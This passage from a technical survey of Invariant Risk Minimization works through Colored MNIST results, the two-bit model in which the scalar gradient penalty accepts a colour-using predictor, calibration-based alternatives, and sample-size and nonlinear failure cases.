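| Fishr | 67.49% | 4.37 |
| IRM Games | 65.69% | 8.75 |

The ERM row shows why the gap should be reported with the average. A rule that always follows the colour has an accuracy of 1 − p, which averages 50% over the 19 environments, the same as random guessing. But its gap is 90 points, and the gap for random guessing is zero.

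Two well-chosen test environments would give the same information as the 19, because the accuracy of a fixed model is linear in p, apart from sampling error. Each environment mixes the same two populations, one in which the colour always matches the label and one in which it never does, and p changes only the proportions. The average over the 19 environments therefore equals the accuracy at p = 0.5, and the gap is 0.9 times the difference between the accuracies at p = 0 and p = 1.

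The straight line also explains the reversal. IRM Games has the lowest average of the three methods and the largest gap, yet it comes first at p = 0.9. This is possible only if its accuracy rises with p, from about 62% at p = 0.1 to nearly 70% at p = 0.9. So it had learned to use the colour slightly in reverse rather than ignore it, which raises its accuracy in the one environment that everybody tests on. A model that always predicted the opposite of the label the colour suggests would score 90% there, above the 75% of the best invariant predictor.

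At p = 0.5 the colour carries no information about the label, so accuracy depends only on how often a model identifies the digit group correctly. If that frequency is a, the accuracy is 0.25 + 0.5a. The averages in the table then imply that the grey model identified the group correctly about 97% of the time and IRMv1 about 84%. By this measure, IRMv1's poor digit recognition is a bigger weakness than its remaining use of the colour.

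The table makes the ranking of the best methods look more certain than it is. Zhang and colleagues report 67.05% for Fishr in a figure caption, which puts it behind IRMv1, and 67.88% in another table. The spread between these values is larger than the difference between Fishr and IRMv1. The contrast with IRM Games is more reliable, because its gap is about twice as large as that of either method.

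Zhang and colleagues also applied the 19 environments to training data with class, digit and colour imbalances like those described above. With small training batches, which improved every IRM method, IRMv1's average fell from 68.33% to 65.39%, 64.89% and 66.12% respectively. The grey model also lost between one and three points, so IRM caused only part of the decline. These losses are much smaller than in the risk extrapolation paper, where accuracy fell to chance when the environments hardly overlapped.

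Some recent work has moved away from the single reversed environment. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) uses a variant in which the label depends on whether the digit is even or odd. It tests models with the usual link between colour and label, a reversed link and no link, and compares the accuracy in each case with the best any predictor could achieve. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) keeps the 25% label noise and also rotates the digits differently in each environment, but uses the result only as a diagnostic.

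All 19 of Zhang and colleagues' environments still colour the digits by the same rule and change only its error rate. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) instead estimates the worst error rate a trained classifier could have if the mechanism that assigns the colours changed. These estimates were about 95% for ERM, 90% for training on the worst group and 65% for IRM. Even IRM's worst case is worse than guessing, while a perfect digit reader would be wrong only 25% of the time however the colours were assigned.

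## Predictors the gradient condition accepts although they are not invariant

The gradient penalty can be exactly zero, even with unlimited data, for a predictor that violates the exact constraint. Arjovsky and colleagues warned of this in 2019, using the null predictor as an example. Multiplying its output by any number still gives zero, so the risk is the same for every multiplier and its derivative is zero in every environment. This does no harm in the running example, because Y averages zero in every environment. But where the average label differs between environments, the null predictor has zero penalty even though it is not invariant.

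"Invariant Risk Minimization" (2019) argued that the risk term should discard such a predictor, because its risk is high. More generally, it argued that minimising the risk would drive Φ towards a representation on which 1.0 is the best of all classifiers, not only the best multiplier. This is true for a single environment, where the lowest-risk predictor is the average label given the input, which no further processing can improve. With several environments, the predictor with the lowest total risk need not be the best in any of them. The paper left open whether the risk term and the penalty together would rule out every non-invariant predictor.

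In practice, the risk term does not always rule out even the null predictor. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* reports that, in some of its image experiments, IRMv1 often produced networks that output zero for every input, even when the penalty was applied only in the later phase of training.

### Three sets of predictors

Kamath and colleagues answered the open question by comparing the sets of predictors that pass the exact constraint, the scalar version (IRM_S) and the linear version, whose classifier is linear in d features. For squared and logistic loss, the sets are related as follows:

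accepted by the exact constraint ⊆ accepted by the scalar version = accepted by the linear version, for every d

The inclusion holds because the exact constraint already considers rescaling, and this argument works for any class of classifiers that contains all multiples of its members. The scalar test is therefore the most permissive of these tests. For example, a test that uses a small neural network on top of the features accepts only predictors that the scalar test also accepts.

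The scalar version minimises the risk over a larger set, so its solution never has a higher training risk than the exact solution. The two solutions differ when the larger set contains a non-invariant predictor with a lower training risk than the best invariant one.

### The two-bit model

Kamath and colleagues found such a predictor in their two-bit model, where X1 stands for the digit group and X2 for the colour. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. X1 and X2 are copies of Y whose signs flip independently, X1 with probability α, which is the same in every environment, and X2 with probability β, which varies.

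The original experiment corresponds to α = 0.25, with β = 0.1 and 0.2 in training. There the scalar version and the exact objective both return 0.5·X1, which has a loss (half the squared error) of 0.375 in every environment. ERM's predictor follows the colour, and its loss rises to 0.985 when β = 0.9, which is worse than the null predictor's loss of 0.5.

The two objectives disagree when α = 0.1 and the training environments have β = 0.2 and 0.25. The digit is now the more reliable input in both environments, so this problem might seem easier than the original.

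To find the predictors that pass the scalar test, write a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β. These are the averages of X1·Y and X2·Y, and the average of X1·X2 is ab. The solutions that matter here are odd, meaning that the prediction changes sign when both inputs do. With two inputs of this kind, every odd predictor has the form w1·X1 + w2·X2. Its derivative with respect to the dummy classifier is zero when

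w1² + w2² + 2ab·w1·w2 = a·w1 + b·w2

Collecting the terms that contain b gives

(w1² + w2² − a·w1) + b·w2·(2a·w1 − 1) = 0

The left side is a straight line in b. If it is zero in two environments with different values of b, both its constant term and its slope must be zero. The slope is zero in two cases:

- If w2 = 0, the constant term requires w1 = 0 or w1 = a. These are the null predictor and the digit rule a·X1, which are also the two predictors that the exact constraint accepts.
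- If w1 = 1/(2a), the constant term requires w2 = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)).

With a = 0.8, the second case gives w1 = 0.625 and w2 = ±0.331. The positive sign gives a mixed predictor that outputs 0.9557 when both inputs are 1 and 0.2943 when X1 is 1 and X2 is −1. This predictor passes the scalar test even though it uses the colour.

The mixed predictor compares with the others as follows. The outputs are for X1 = 1, and those for X1 = −1 have the opposite sign.

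| Predictor | Output, colour agrees with digit | Output, colour disagrees | Loss, β = 0.2 | Loss, β = 0.25 | Loss, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Exact objective (0.8·X1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar version (mixed) | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Null predictor | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(The paper prints 0.28 for ERM in the last column, but the outputs it lists for ERM give 0.30. The figure 0.28 is ERM's loss at β = 0.8.)

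The mixed predictor has a lower training loss than the digit rule, so it is the scalar version's solution. The mixed predictor puts more weight on colour than ERM's predictor does (0.331 against 0.246) and has a higher loss than ERM's when the colours are reversed. As the penalty weight λ increases, IRMv1's solution moves smoothly from ERM's predictor towards the mixed one and relies more on colour.

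Using the mixed predictor here harms the predicted probabilities but not the predicted classes. All three trained predictors take their sign from X1, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment. The sign follows X1 whenever a is below 1, because 1/(2a) then exceeds √(1/2 − 1/(4a²)).

The 2019 expectation that the risk term would remove such predictors does hold for others that pass the test. One of them predicts 0.8·X1 on red images and zero on green ones. Rescaling leaves the zeros unchanged, and 0.8 is already the best multiple of X1 on red images, so the derivative with respect to the scale is zero in every environment. But the predictor's loss is 0.34 in every environment, nearly twice that of the digit rule, so the risk term removes it.

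### When the failure occurs

The mixed predictor exists only if the number under the square root is positive, which requires a² > 1/2. This holds when α is below 0.1464 or, by symmetry, above 0.8536. The original Colored MNIST has α = 0.25, outside this range. The heavy label noise that makes ERM rely on colour therefore also prevents this failure in the scalar version.

The mixed predictor must also have the lower training risk. Any predictor that passes the scalar test satisfies E[f²] = E[f·Y], so its loss is ½(1 − E[f·Y]). For the mixed predictor this comes to ¼ − ½·b·w2, and for the digit rule it is ½(1 − a²). The mixed predictor wins when the average of b over the training environments exceeds a·√(2a² − 1). In terms of the flip rates, these are the limits:

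| Digit flip rate α | The scalar version picks the mixed predictor if the average β is below |
|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 |

In every row the limit on β is higher than α, so the failure can occur even when the colour predicts the label less accurately than the digit does. As α approaches zero, the digit rule becomes nearly perfect and the range of β in which the mixed predictor outperforms it shrinks to nothing.

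Logistic loss has the same problem. With α = 0.05 and training environments at β = 0.1 and 0.2, the digit rule outputs 2.94 when X1 = 1, which is the log-odds of a 95% probability. Kamath and colleagues found a mixed predictor that also passes the scalar test. When X1 = 1, it outputs 4.98 if the colour agrees with the digit and 0.90 if it does not. Its cross-entropy is 0.12 and 0.17 in the two training environments, compared with 0.20 for the digit rule. At β = 0.9, its cross-entropy rises to 0.52, while the digit rule's stays at 0.20. With logistic loss, this failure occurs when α is below about 0.077.

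### Why more environments do not help

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a paper on text classification, states the usual condition for IRM's success, which is that the spurious correlation varies across the training environments while the useful one stays the same. The two-bit example meets this condition. Adding environments does not exclude the mixed predictor either, because the derivative is linear in b, so if it is zero for two values of β, it is zero for all of them. The predictors that satisfy the gradient condition in one environment form an ellipse in the plane of w1 and w2. The ellipses for all values of β pass through the same four points: the null predictor, the digit rule and the two mixed predictors.

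Adding an environment with the colours reversed would not remove the mixed predictor from the accepted set. It would only change the risks used to choose among the four accepted predictors. Kamath and colleagues calculate that the scalar version chooses the digit rule when the average β over the training environments is between 0.29 and 0.71. Above that range, it chooses the other mixed predictor, which uses the colour in reverse. If β is below 0.28 in every training environment, the scalar version chooses the same wrong predictor as it does with two environments, however many there are.

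This does not contradict Theorem 9, the linear guarantee in the 2019 paper. That theorem assumes that the noise in Y is independent of the causal factors, which cannot hold here because the possible values of the error Y − 0.8·X1 depend on X1. They are 0.2 and −1.8 when X1 = 1, and −0.2 and 1.8 when X1 = −1. The environments also fail the theorem's diversity condition, however many there are. They differ in only one number, so for the mixed predictor the vectors q_e, which have to span enough dimensions, all lie on one line.

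A better choice of λ does not help either. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) examines the pair β = 0.11 and β = 0.4, again with α = 0.1. The mixed predictor has losses of 0.12 and 0.22, which total 0.34, while the digit rule's losses total 0.36. Both have a penalty of zero, so the mixed predictor has the lower penalised loss at every λ.

They propose adding a second penalty on the variance of the risks, and prove that in the two-bit model the combined conditions accept exactly the invariant predictors. The variance penalty excludes the mixed predictor because its loss, ¼ − ½·b·w2, changes with b, while the losses of the digit rule and the null predictor do not. This fix requires the label noise to be the same in every environment, which is not true in the running example.

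### Calibration at every output or on average

A predictor is *calibrated* if each of its outputs equals the average label of the examples that receive it. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder et al., 2021) uses calibration to detect spurious correlations. Suppose a model gives some patients a 90% probability of illness, and 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The features behind that score then have a different relationship to illness in each hospital, so the model probably relies on an unstable correlation.

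A classifier that is calibrated in every training environment is provably invariant across them. Conversely, if a classifier is invariant, there is a single function that, applied to its output, makes it calibrated in all of them without raising its squared error in any. This function is needed because an invariant classifier can be miscalibrated in the same way in every environment.

This shows what the gradient condition leaves out. Let m_e(o) be the average label in environment e among examples with output o. For half the squared error, the two conditions on a predictor are

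calibration: m_e(o) = o, for every output value o

zero gradient: E[ o·(o − m_e(o)) ] = 0

Calibration requires the error o − m_e(o) to be zero at each output separately. The gradient condition only requires a weighted average of these errors to be zero, where each error is weighted by its output's probability and value. Outputs of zero have no weight, so the null predictor always passes.

The mixed predictor's positive and negative errors cancel in the gradient. For images with X1 = 1, its output is 0.956 when the colour agrees with the digit and 0.294 when it does not. The next table gives the average label for these images and the contribution of each kind of image to the gradient. Images with X1 = −1 have the same errors with opposite signs, so they contribute the same amounts.

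| β | Share of images that agree | True average, agree | Contribution, agree | True average, disagree | Contribution, disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 74% | 0.946 | +0.0069 | 0.385 | −0.0069 |
| 0.25 | 70% | 0.929 | +0.0182 | 0.500 | −0.0182 |
| 0.9 | 18% | 0 | +0.1644 | 0.976 | −0.1644 |

In both training environments, the predictor is slightly too confident when the colour agrees with the digit and not confident enough when it disagrees. In the last row, the predictor outputs 0.956 where the true average is 0 and 0.294 where the true average is 0.976, but the gradient is still exactly zero.

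Recalibrating the mixed predictor would lower its loss by only about 0.001 and 0.007 in the training environments (β = 0.2 and β = 0.25), but by 0.27 at β = 0.9. The exact constraint rejects this predictor, but a version that tolerated violations of 0.01 would accept it, as the gradient condition does.

The direction of the errors can also differ between environments. In the logistic example, the mixed predictor gives probabilities of 99.3% when the colour agrees and 71.2% when it disagrees. The true figures are 99.4% and 67.9% at β = 0.1, and 98.7% and 82.6% at β = 0.2. On the disagreeing images, the predictor is overconfident at β = 0.1 and underconfident at β = 0.2.

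If the inputs and label are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, the gradient condition accepts only invariant linear predictors. For a linear predictor with output o, the average label given o is m_e(o) = k_e·o, so the gradient condition becomes (1 − k_e)·E[o²] = 0. Any nonzero predictor must therefore have k_e = 1, which makes it calibrated at every output. This is why restricting the classifier to one number made no difference in the running example. In the two-bit model, by contrast, an odd predictor has two free outputs, but the gradient condition gives only one equation per environment.

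With an added intercept, the test would also check whether shifting all the outputs would help. This would catch the null predictor whenever the average label is not zero, but not the mixed predictor, whose errors average zero by symmetry. Testing against the cube of the output would catch the mixed predictor, because the cube gives the two outputs different relative weights and the errors no longer cancel. This partly answers another question that Arjovsky and colleagues left open, about the benefits of testing against nonlinear classifiers.

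Wald and colleagues use a penalty that is zero only if the classifier is calibrated at every output. It multiplies the calibration errors of every pair of examples and gives more weight to pairs with similar outputs. They apply it to the two-bit model, plotting each odd predictor as a point in a plane. In a single environment, the predictors with zero IRMv1 penalty form a curve, while those with zero calibration penalty are isolated points. Of these isolated points, the training environments share only the digit rule and the constant predictor, and the risk term then selects the digit rule.

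They also compared calibration error and the IRMv1 penalty as criteria for choosing a model. They trained 100 models each with ERM, IRM and their own method on Colored MNIST and measured both quantities on held-out data from the training environments. They measured calibration with the *expected calibration error*, which sorts predictions into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. This error had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in the test environment, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty.

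So calibration was the better guide on this benchmark, but the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from cancelling errors, because the IRMv1 penalty has other weaknesses, such as its dependence on the size of the outputs.

Varied environments are still needed with calibration. For a binary label with Gaussian features, Wald and colleagues prove that a linear classifier calibrated in more than 2d environments ignores all d spurious features if the environments are in general position. If the spurious features are independent and have equal variances within each environment, d + 2 environments are enough. The exact objective needs one fewer in the similar model of Rosenfeld and co-authors, because minimising the risk rules out some predictors that calibration alone would accept.

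These results require perfect calibration, which no trained model has. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) extends the equivalence to approximate calibration. It reweights the examples of a single pooled dataset to match each environment in turn. If the average squared calibration error is at most ε under each of these weightings, no function applied to the output can lower the risk in any environment by more than 2√ε. A small IRMv1 penalty does not guarantee this, because in the last row of the table the penalty is zero and the loss can still fall by 0.27.

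Calibration can also be used to measure how invariant a trained model is. Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, compare IRMv1 and several of its variants by how much their expected calibration error varies across environments. They use the variation rather than the size of the error because a model that is off by 0.1 in the same direction in every environment is still invariant. IB-IRM, which adds a penalty on feature variance to IRMv1, had the most consistent calibration error.

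This measure reduces each environment to one average, so two environments can have the same average calibration error even when their errors occur at different outputs. Yoshida and Naganuma also assume that models are overconfident throughout, so absolute errors do not hide differences in sign. The mixed predictor violates that assumption in both training environments.

### The failure in neural networks

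These calculations assume a model that reads the digits perfectly and an optimiser that finds the global minimum. Kamath and colleagues checked whether the failure also occurs when neither assumption holds. They trained networks on coloured digits with squared loss, using the flip rates of the failing example, and repeated each experiment 100 times with random hyperparameters and training splits. They drew the hyperparameters from the 2019 paper's ranges, with λ between 100 and 1,000,000 after a warm-up.

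The design removes an advantage IRMv1 had in the original experiment. Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's hyperparameters using performance in both the training and test environments, but chose ERM's arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues instead compared the whole distribution of results for each method and marked the run with the lowest training objective, which can be identified without test data.

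On the original flip rates, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM, though higher than the best invariant predictor's. But the run with the lowest training objective did notably worse on the test set than the null predictor. On the flip rates of the failing example, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, and for both methods, choosing by the training objective gave a model about as good as the null predictor.

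The failure is weaker in networks than in theory, which predicts that IRMv1 should do worse than ERM. Kamath and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the network receives digit and colour mixed in one image. When they used separate branches for the grey image and the colour, which is closer to the two-bit model, IRMv1's disadvantage became more apparent. It was clearest when they also swapped the roles of the inputs, making colour the stable feature and the digit the spurious one. With logistic loss the failure was generally harder to see, but it again showed up more when colour was the stable feature.

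Misread digits could explain part of this pattern. If a network misreads the digit group at random in a fraction r of the images, its reading disagrees with the label at a rate of 0.1 + 0.8r. Once r exceeds about 6%, this rate passes the cutoff of 0.1464 and the mixed predictor no longer exists. A network hardly ever misreads the colour, so the rate stays close to 0.1 when the colour is the stable feature.

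## Small penalties, finite samples and nonlinear representations

The mixed predictor of the two-bit model has a penalty of exactly zero on the true distributions. In practice, the penalty has to be computed from a sample, where it is small but not zero. A small positive penalty doesn't show whether a predictor is right, because sampling noise can give the right predictor a positive penalty, and a predictor that relies on spurious features can also have a tiny one.

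### When sampling noise rules out the right predictor

Kamath and colleagues illustrate the effect of noise with two versions of the same three environments. Each environment is written as a pair (α, β), where α is the rate at which the digit disagrees with the label and β is the rate at which the colour does.

| Version | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | (0.25, 0.1) | (0.25, 0.2) | (0.25, 0.3) |
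| Perturbed | (0.245, 0.105) | (0.255, 0.195) | (0.251, 0.302) |

In the unperturbed version, the exact objective and the scalar version both return the digit rule, 0.5·X1. In the perturbed version, the average label among examples with X1 = 1 is 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498 in the three environments, so the digit no longer satisfies the constraint. Only the null predictor does, because the labels are still perfectly balanced in every environment. In a real sample the label frequencies would also differ slightly, so probably no predictor would satisfy the exact constraint, but the null predictor would still satisfy the scalar version.

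The perturbations are no larger than ordinary sampling error. With 7,500 examples, an estimate of a 25% flip rate is typically off by 0.005.

IRMv1 tolerates the noise when λ is moderate. In the perturbed version, the digit rule has a summed risk (half the squared error) of 1.126 and a summed penalty of 0.000051, while the null predictor has a risk of 1.5 and no penalty. The digit rule therefore has a lower loss than the null predictor until λ reaches about 7,300, and a lower loss than ERM's predictor only when λ exceeds about 41.

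At the upper limit, the minimiser jumps from the digit rule to the null predictor instead of shrinking towards it. This happens because the predictor halfway between them, 0.25·X1, has a penalty about 230 times that of the digit rule. Kamath and colleagues solved IRMv1 for both versions and found similar solutions for small λ, but as λ grew, the perturbed version abruptly gave the null predictor.

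The upper limit on λ grows with the sample size. With n examples per environment, the summed penalty of the digit rule on the sample averages about 0.56/n, so the null predictor typically has the lower objective once λ exceeds about two thirds of n. But if λ is fixed, the minimiser keeps some weight on the colour however large the sample is. So λ should increase with the sample size, and in this example more slowly than n. The solution then approaches that of the scalar version, which can itself be wrong, as it is when α = 0.1.

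For the exact objective, Kamath and colleagues suggest accepting any classifier whose risk in each environment is within a fixed ε of the best, but they leave open how to implement this. With ε = 0.01, this rule would also accept the mixed predictor.

Experiments with neural networks have given conflicting results on the effect of small differences in label noise between environments. Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, made labels up to 5 points noisier in the environment with the more reliable colours. IRMv1's accuracy on reversed colours fell as the difference grew. Choe and colleagues had found an improvement at a difference of 5 points.

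### How much data the constraint needs

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* puts the tolerance on the gradient instead, requiring the squared derivative, averaged over the environments, to be at most ε. It estimates this quantity from pairs of examples, as the 2019 formula does. This makes the estimate an average of independent terms, so standard inequalities bound its error.

The simplest results assume a finite set of H candidate predictors, a loss of at most L and a derivative of at most L′ in absolute value on any example. With probability at least 1 − δ, these sample sizes are sufficient:

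| Method and setting | Sufficient number of examples | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | (8L²/ν²)·log(2H/δ) | Risk within ν of the lowest |
| IRM, same average label for every input | the larger of (8L²/ν²)·log(4H/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²)·log(2/δ) | Risk within ν of the lowest |
| IRM, confounded or anticausal data, linear model | (16L′⁴/ε²)·log(2H/δ) | Squared distance from the causal weights at most ε |

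The second row describes *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change between environments but the average label for a given input does not. In this case, ERM and IRM have the same solution with unlimited data. The term with ε does not depend on H, because only the correct predictor has to pass the test on the sample. For a large set of candidates, the first term dominates, and the two methods need nearly the same amount of data.

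In the third row, a hidden common cause links some inputs to the label, or the label causes some of the inputs. ERM then converges to the wrong weights even with unlimited data. IRM approaches the causal weights, but halving its distance to them takes sixteen times as much data.

This guarantee assumes that the causal weights are among the candidates and that the environments meet a stricter form of the diversity condition in Theorem 9. The number of environments must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, or to its p-th power if the label is a polynomial of degree p in the causes. The guarantee also assumes that no candidate has weights close to zero, which excludes the null predictor chosen in the perturbed example. The current version of the proof corrects an error in an earlier version without changing the main findings.

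A more general bound makes no assumption about how the data arose, but no candidate's true penalty can be too close to ε, or sampling error could put that candidate on the wrong side of ε. If κ is the smallest gap between a true penalty and ε, the number of examples must exceed log(4H/δ) times the larger of 16L′⁴/κ² and 8L²/ν².

The bound is conservative for the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. With squared loss, the ERM predictor has an average penalty of 0.0018 and the digit rule has zero, so the best ε is halfway between them, which gives κ = 0.0009. With L′ = 2, a thousand candidates and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 3.6 billion examples. But with 25,000 examples per environment, sampling noise gives the digit rule an average penalty of only 0.0000075, so comparing the two penalties directly would easily tell the predictors apart. The bounds are useful for understanding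 how the data requirement grows, but not for estimating its size.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* also compares the methods on the original Colored MNIST, called the anticausal variant, and on three new variants. In the confounded variant, the colour depends on whether the label has been flipped, not on the label itself. The hybrid variant colours about 80% of the images by the anticausal rule and the rest by the confounded one. In the covariate-shift variant, the labels have no noise and the colours are random, but the dataset keeps mostly images whose colour matches the label. λ was chosen with held-out data from the training environments. The table gives the percentage error in the test environment, first for ERM and then for IRM.

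| Training examples | Covariate shift | Anticausal | Confounded | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 23.9 / 28.9 | 75.2 / 74.9 | 67.9 / 67.6 | 62.9 / 61.1 |
| 10,000 | 15.8 / 14.8 | 74.7 / 60.4 | 66.9 / 59.3 | 62.1 / 51.5 |
| 30,000 | 9.9 / 11.2 | 69.9 / 49.6 | 67.3 / 47.0 | 60.5 / 35.0 |
| 60,000 | 8.2 / 9.6 | 72.0 / 32.8 | 67.6 / 44.9 | 59.7 / 32.8 |

Under covariate shift, neither method is consistently better. In the other three variants, IRM has little or no advantage at 5,000 examples and a large advantage at 60,000, although its result of 44.9% in the confounded variant is not much better than guessing.

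Linear regression with ten inputs gave a different pattern for confounded data. IRM's squared error in the weights was 0.59 with 50 examples, against 1.48 for ERM, but with 2,000 examples both errors were 0.07. ERM has only a slight bias from confounding in this setup, so more data removes most of its error. On the anticausal version, IRM's error stopped falling at about 0.54, compared with roughly 0.77 for ERM. The largest λ tested there was 0.1, which may have been too small to remove the spurious inputs.

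### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that unlimited data does not make a small penalty trustworthy when the representation is nonlinear. They use the same Gaussian model as in their linear result, with invariant features z_c and d_e spurious features z_e whose mean is y·μ_e in environment e. The input can now be any function of these features, as long as different features give different inputs. The representation can therefore recover z_c and z_e exactly. Their construction has four steps, described here for spurious features with variance 1:

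1. Draw a ball around each training mean μ_e and another around −μ_e, so that both classes are covered. The squared radius is c·d_e for some number c above 1. Since the squared distance of an example from its own mean averages d_e, nearly all training examples fall inside a ball.
2. Inside the balls, let the representation output z_c and replace z_e with zeros.
3. Outside the balls, let it output both z_c and z_e.
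4. On top, put the classifier that ERM would choose for all the features.

Inside the balls, this predictor is the best invariant one. Outside, it is ERM's.

The penalty comes only from the examples outside. The balls are symmetric, so an example is equally likely to fall inside one whichever class it belongs to. Knowing that an example is inside therefore says nothing about its label, and the invariant classifier remains optimal there. If a fraction p of the training data lies outside, the gradient is at most p times the typical size of the features, and the penalty is proportional to p². This fraction is at most

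exp( −d_e · min(c − 1, (c − 1)²) / 8 )

With 100 spurious features and c = 2, the probability of such an example is less than four in a million, so a sample of 50,000 images would probably contain none.

This theorem penalizes the squared gradient with respect to all the classifier's weights. The result also holds for the penalty with a single multiplier, because the derivative with respect to that multiplier is the dot product of the gradient and the weights, so it is tiny as well. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that the predictor also defeats risk extrapolation, since its risks can differ between environments only through the few examples outside the balls.

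Using the spurious features outside the balls usually lowers the training risk by an amount proportional to p, while the penalty is proportional to p². For small p, the constructed predictor therefore has a lower penalised loss than the truly invariant one unless λ is very large, on the order of 1/p.

Now take a new environment whose mean is 14 units from the centre of every ball. This is a typical distance between two means drawn from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions. The squared distance of its examples from any centre averages about 100 + 200 = 300, while the balls end at 200. More than 99% of the examples therefore fall outside, where the predictor is ERM's. (The theorem requires a larger distance, partly because its proof overstates how widely the new data spread along the line between the means.)

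The last part of the theorem covers reversed correlations, and also assumes that ERM's classifier for the spurious features works reasonably well in each training environment. If the new mean is a sufficiently large negative combination of the training means, and far enough from all the balls, the predictor has an error rate of nearly 97.5% or higher. However, if the new environment exactly reverses a training environment, its mean is −μ_e, the centre of one of the balls, so the predictor behaves invariantly there.

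The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training a neural network would find it. With a finite sample, there may be no examples outside the balls to push the network towards either rule.

Kamath and colleagues reply that the example relies on environments that barely overlap. This is fair as a point about overlap between training and test data, because the predictor can fail only where training data are almost absent. In the two-bit model, all four input pairs are common in every environment, so a predictor cannot follow a second rule on inputs that are rare in training. The objection is weaker if it concerns the training environments alone, because the theorem does not require them to be far apart, and its last part assumes they are fairly similar.

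In a dialogue in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, a fictional student gives photographs and sketches of birds as an example of environments that may not overlap even in the right features. Where the features do overlap, the student suggests training a separate ERM model on each environment and treating strong disagreement between the models as a sign that they rely on spurious correlations.

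Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that if the training environments covered the whole range of possible ones, ERM or worst-environment training would do as well as IRM. Overlapping inputs are a weaker requirement. In Colored MNIST, the two training environments contain the same kinds of images but do not cover the range of colour error rates, and the best invariant predictor does far better than ERM on reversed colours.

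### Near-zero penalties in trained networks

Experiments show that the penalty can be close to zero in networks that still use the colour. Bae and colleagues trained IRMv1 on Colored MNIST with 25,000, about 12,500 and 6,250 images per environment, and the penalty ended close to zero in all three cases. This is IRMv1's accuracy for the first two sizes:

| Images per environment | Test, p = 0.1 | Test, p = 0.2 | Test, p = 0.9 |
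|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 71.4% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| 12,500 | 73.2% | 71.7% | 58.5% |

Halving the data slightly raised accuracy in environments like the training ones, but the drop in accuracy between p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 grew from 4.5 points to 14.7. The network relied more on colour, and the penalty did not reflect this.

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove an inequality that helps to explain this. If the loss is never negative, then in every environment

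(derivative at w = 1.0)² ≤ 2·K·R^e

where K limits how fast the derivative can change with w. The proof takes one gradient step on w, of length 1/K. Such a step lowers the risk by at least the squared derivative divided by 2K, and the risk cannot fall below zero. So a predictor with a very low training risk must have a small penalty, whatever features it uses.

With 25% label noise, no rule based on digit and colour can have a risk close to zero, but a large network can bring its training risk close to zero by memorising the labels. If its outputs are close to ±1 and its half squared error on the training set is 0.0001, its penalty is at most about 0.0002, less than the 0.0018 of the ERM predictor in the two-bit model. A penalty computed on examples that the network has already fitted is therefore a poor measure of invariance.

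Yoshida and Slavakis interpret the theorem as describing a problem that arises when training environments are too similar. But the inequality involves only the risk, so it also applies to very different environments if the network fits them all.

A representation can also have a near-zero penalty because it satisfies the invariance constraint, and still fail in new environments. Bae and colleagues added a second spurious feature to Colored MNIST, a small patch in one corner of the image. The colour disagreed with the label 10% of the time in the first environment and 20% in the second, while the patch disagreed 20% and 10% of the time. Consider a representation that records only whether colour and patch both point to label 1, both point to label 0, or point to different labels. For each of these three values, the average label is the same in both environments, so the representation satisfies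 the exact constraint without using the digit.

A predictor that follows colour and patch when they agree, and uses the digit when they disagree, would be right 94.5% of the time if both features had a 10% error rate and 14.5% if both had a 90% error rate. IRMv1 scored 93.5% and 13.4%. IRMv1 fails here because there are too few environments for the number of spurious features, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear result, so a better penalty for the same constraint would not help.

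### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis propose to make up for limited diversity by computing the penalty for hypothetical environments, an idea they take from risk extrapolation. The risk of a mixture of two environments is the weighted average of their risks, and risk extrapolation also allows negative weights, which represent environments beyond the training ones. The IRMv1 penalty squares an average derivative, so it is not linear in the data distribution and can't be extrapolated directly in this way. Yoshida and Slavakis therefore square the derivative for each example before averaging, which makes the penalty linear.

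Their first method, mm-IRMv1, weights the environments' penalties to make the combined penalty as large as possible, subject to a lower limit on each weight. If two environments have penalties of 1 and 3 and the limit is −1, the weights are −1 and 2, and the combined penalty is 5. Their second method, v-IRMv1, sums the penalties and also penalises their variance across environments.

The new penalty averages the squared derivatives, so it equals the old penalty, which is the square of their average, plus their variance. When the labels are noisy, this variance is not zero even for an invariant predictor. In the running example, the new penalty summed over the two environments is 500 for the causal predictor X1 and about 55 for the ERM predictor, so it favours the wrong one. The new penalty is zero only if, on every example, the model either outputs zero or fits the label perfectly.

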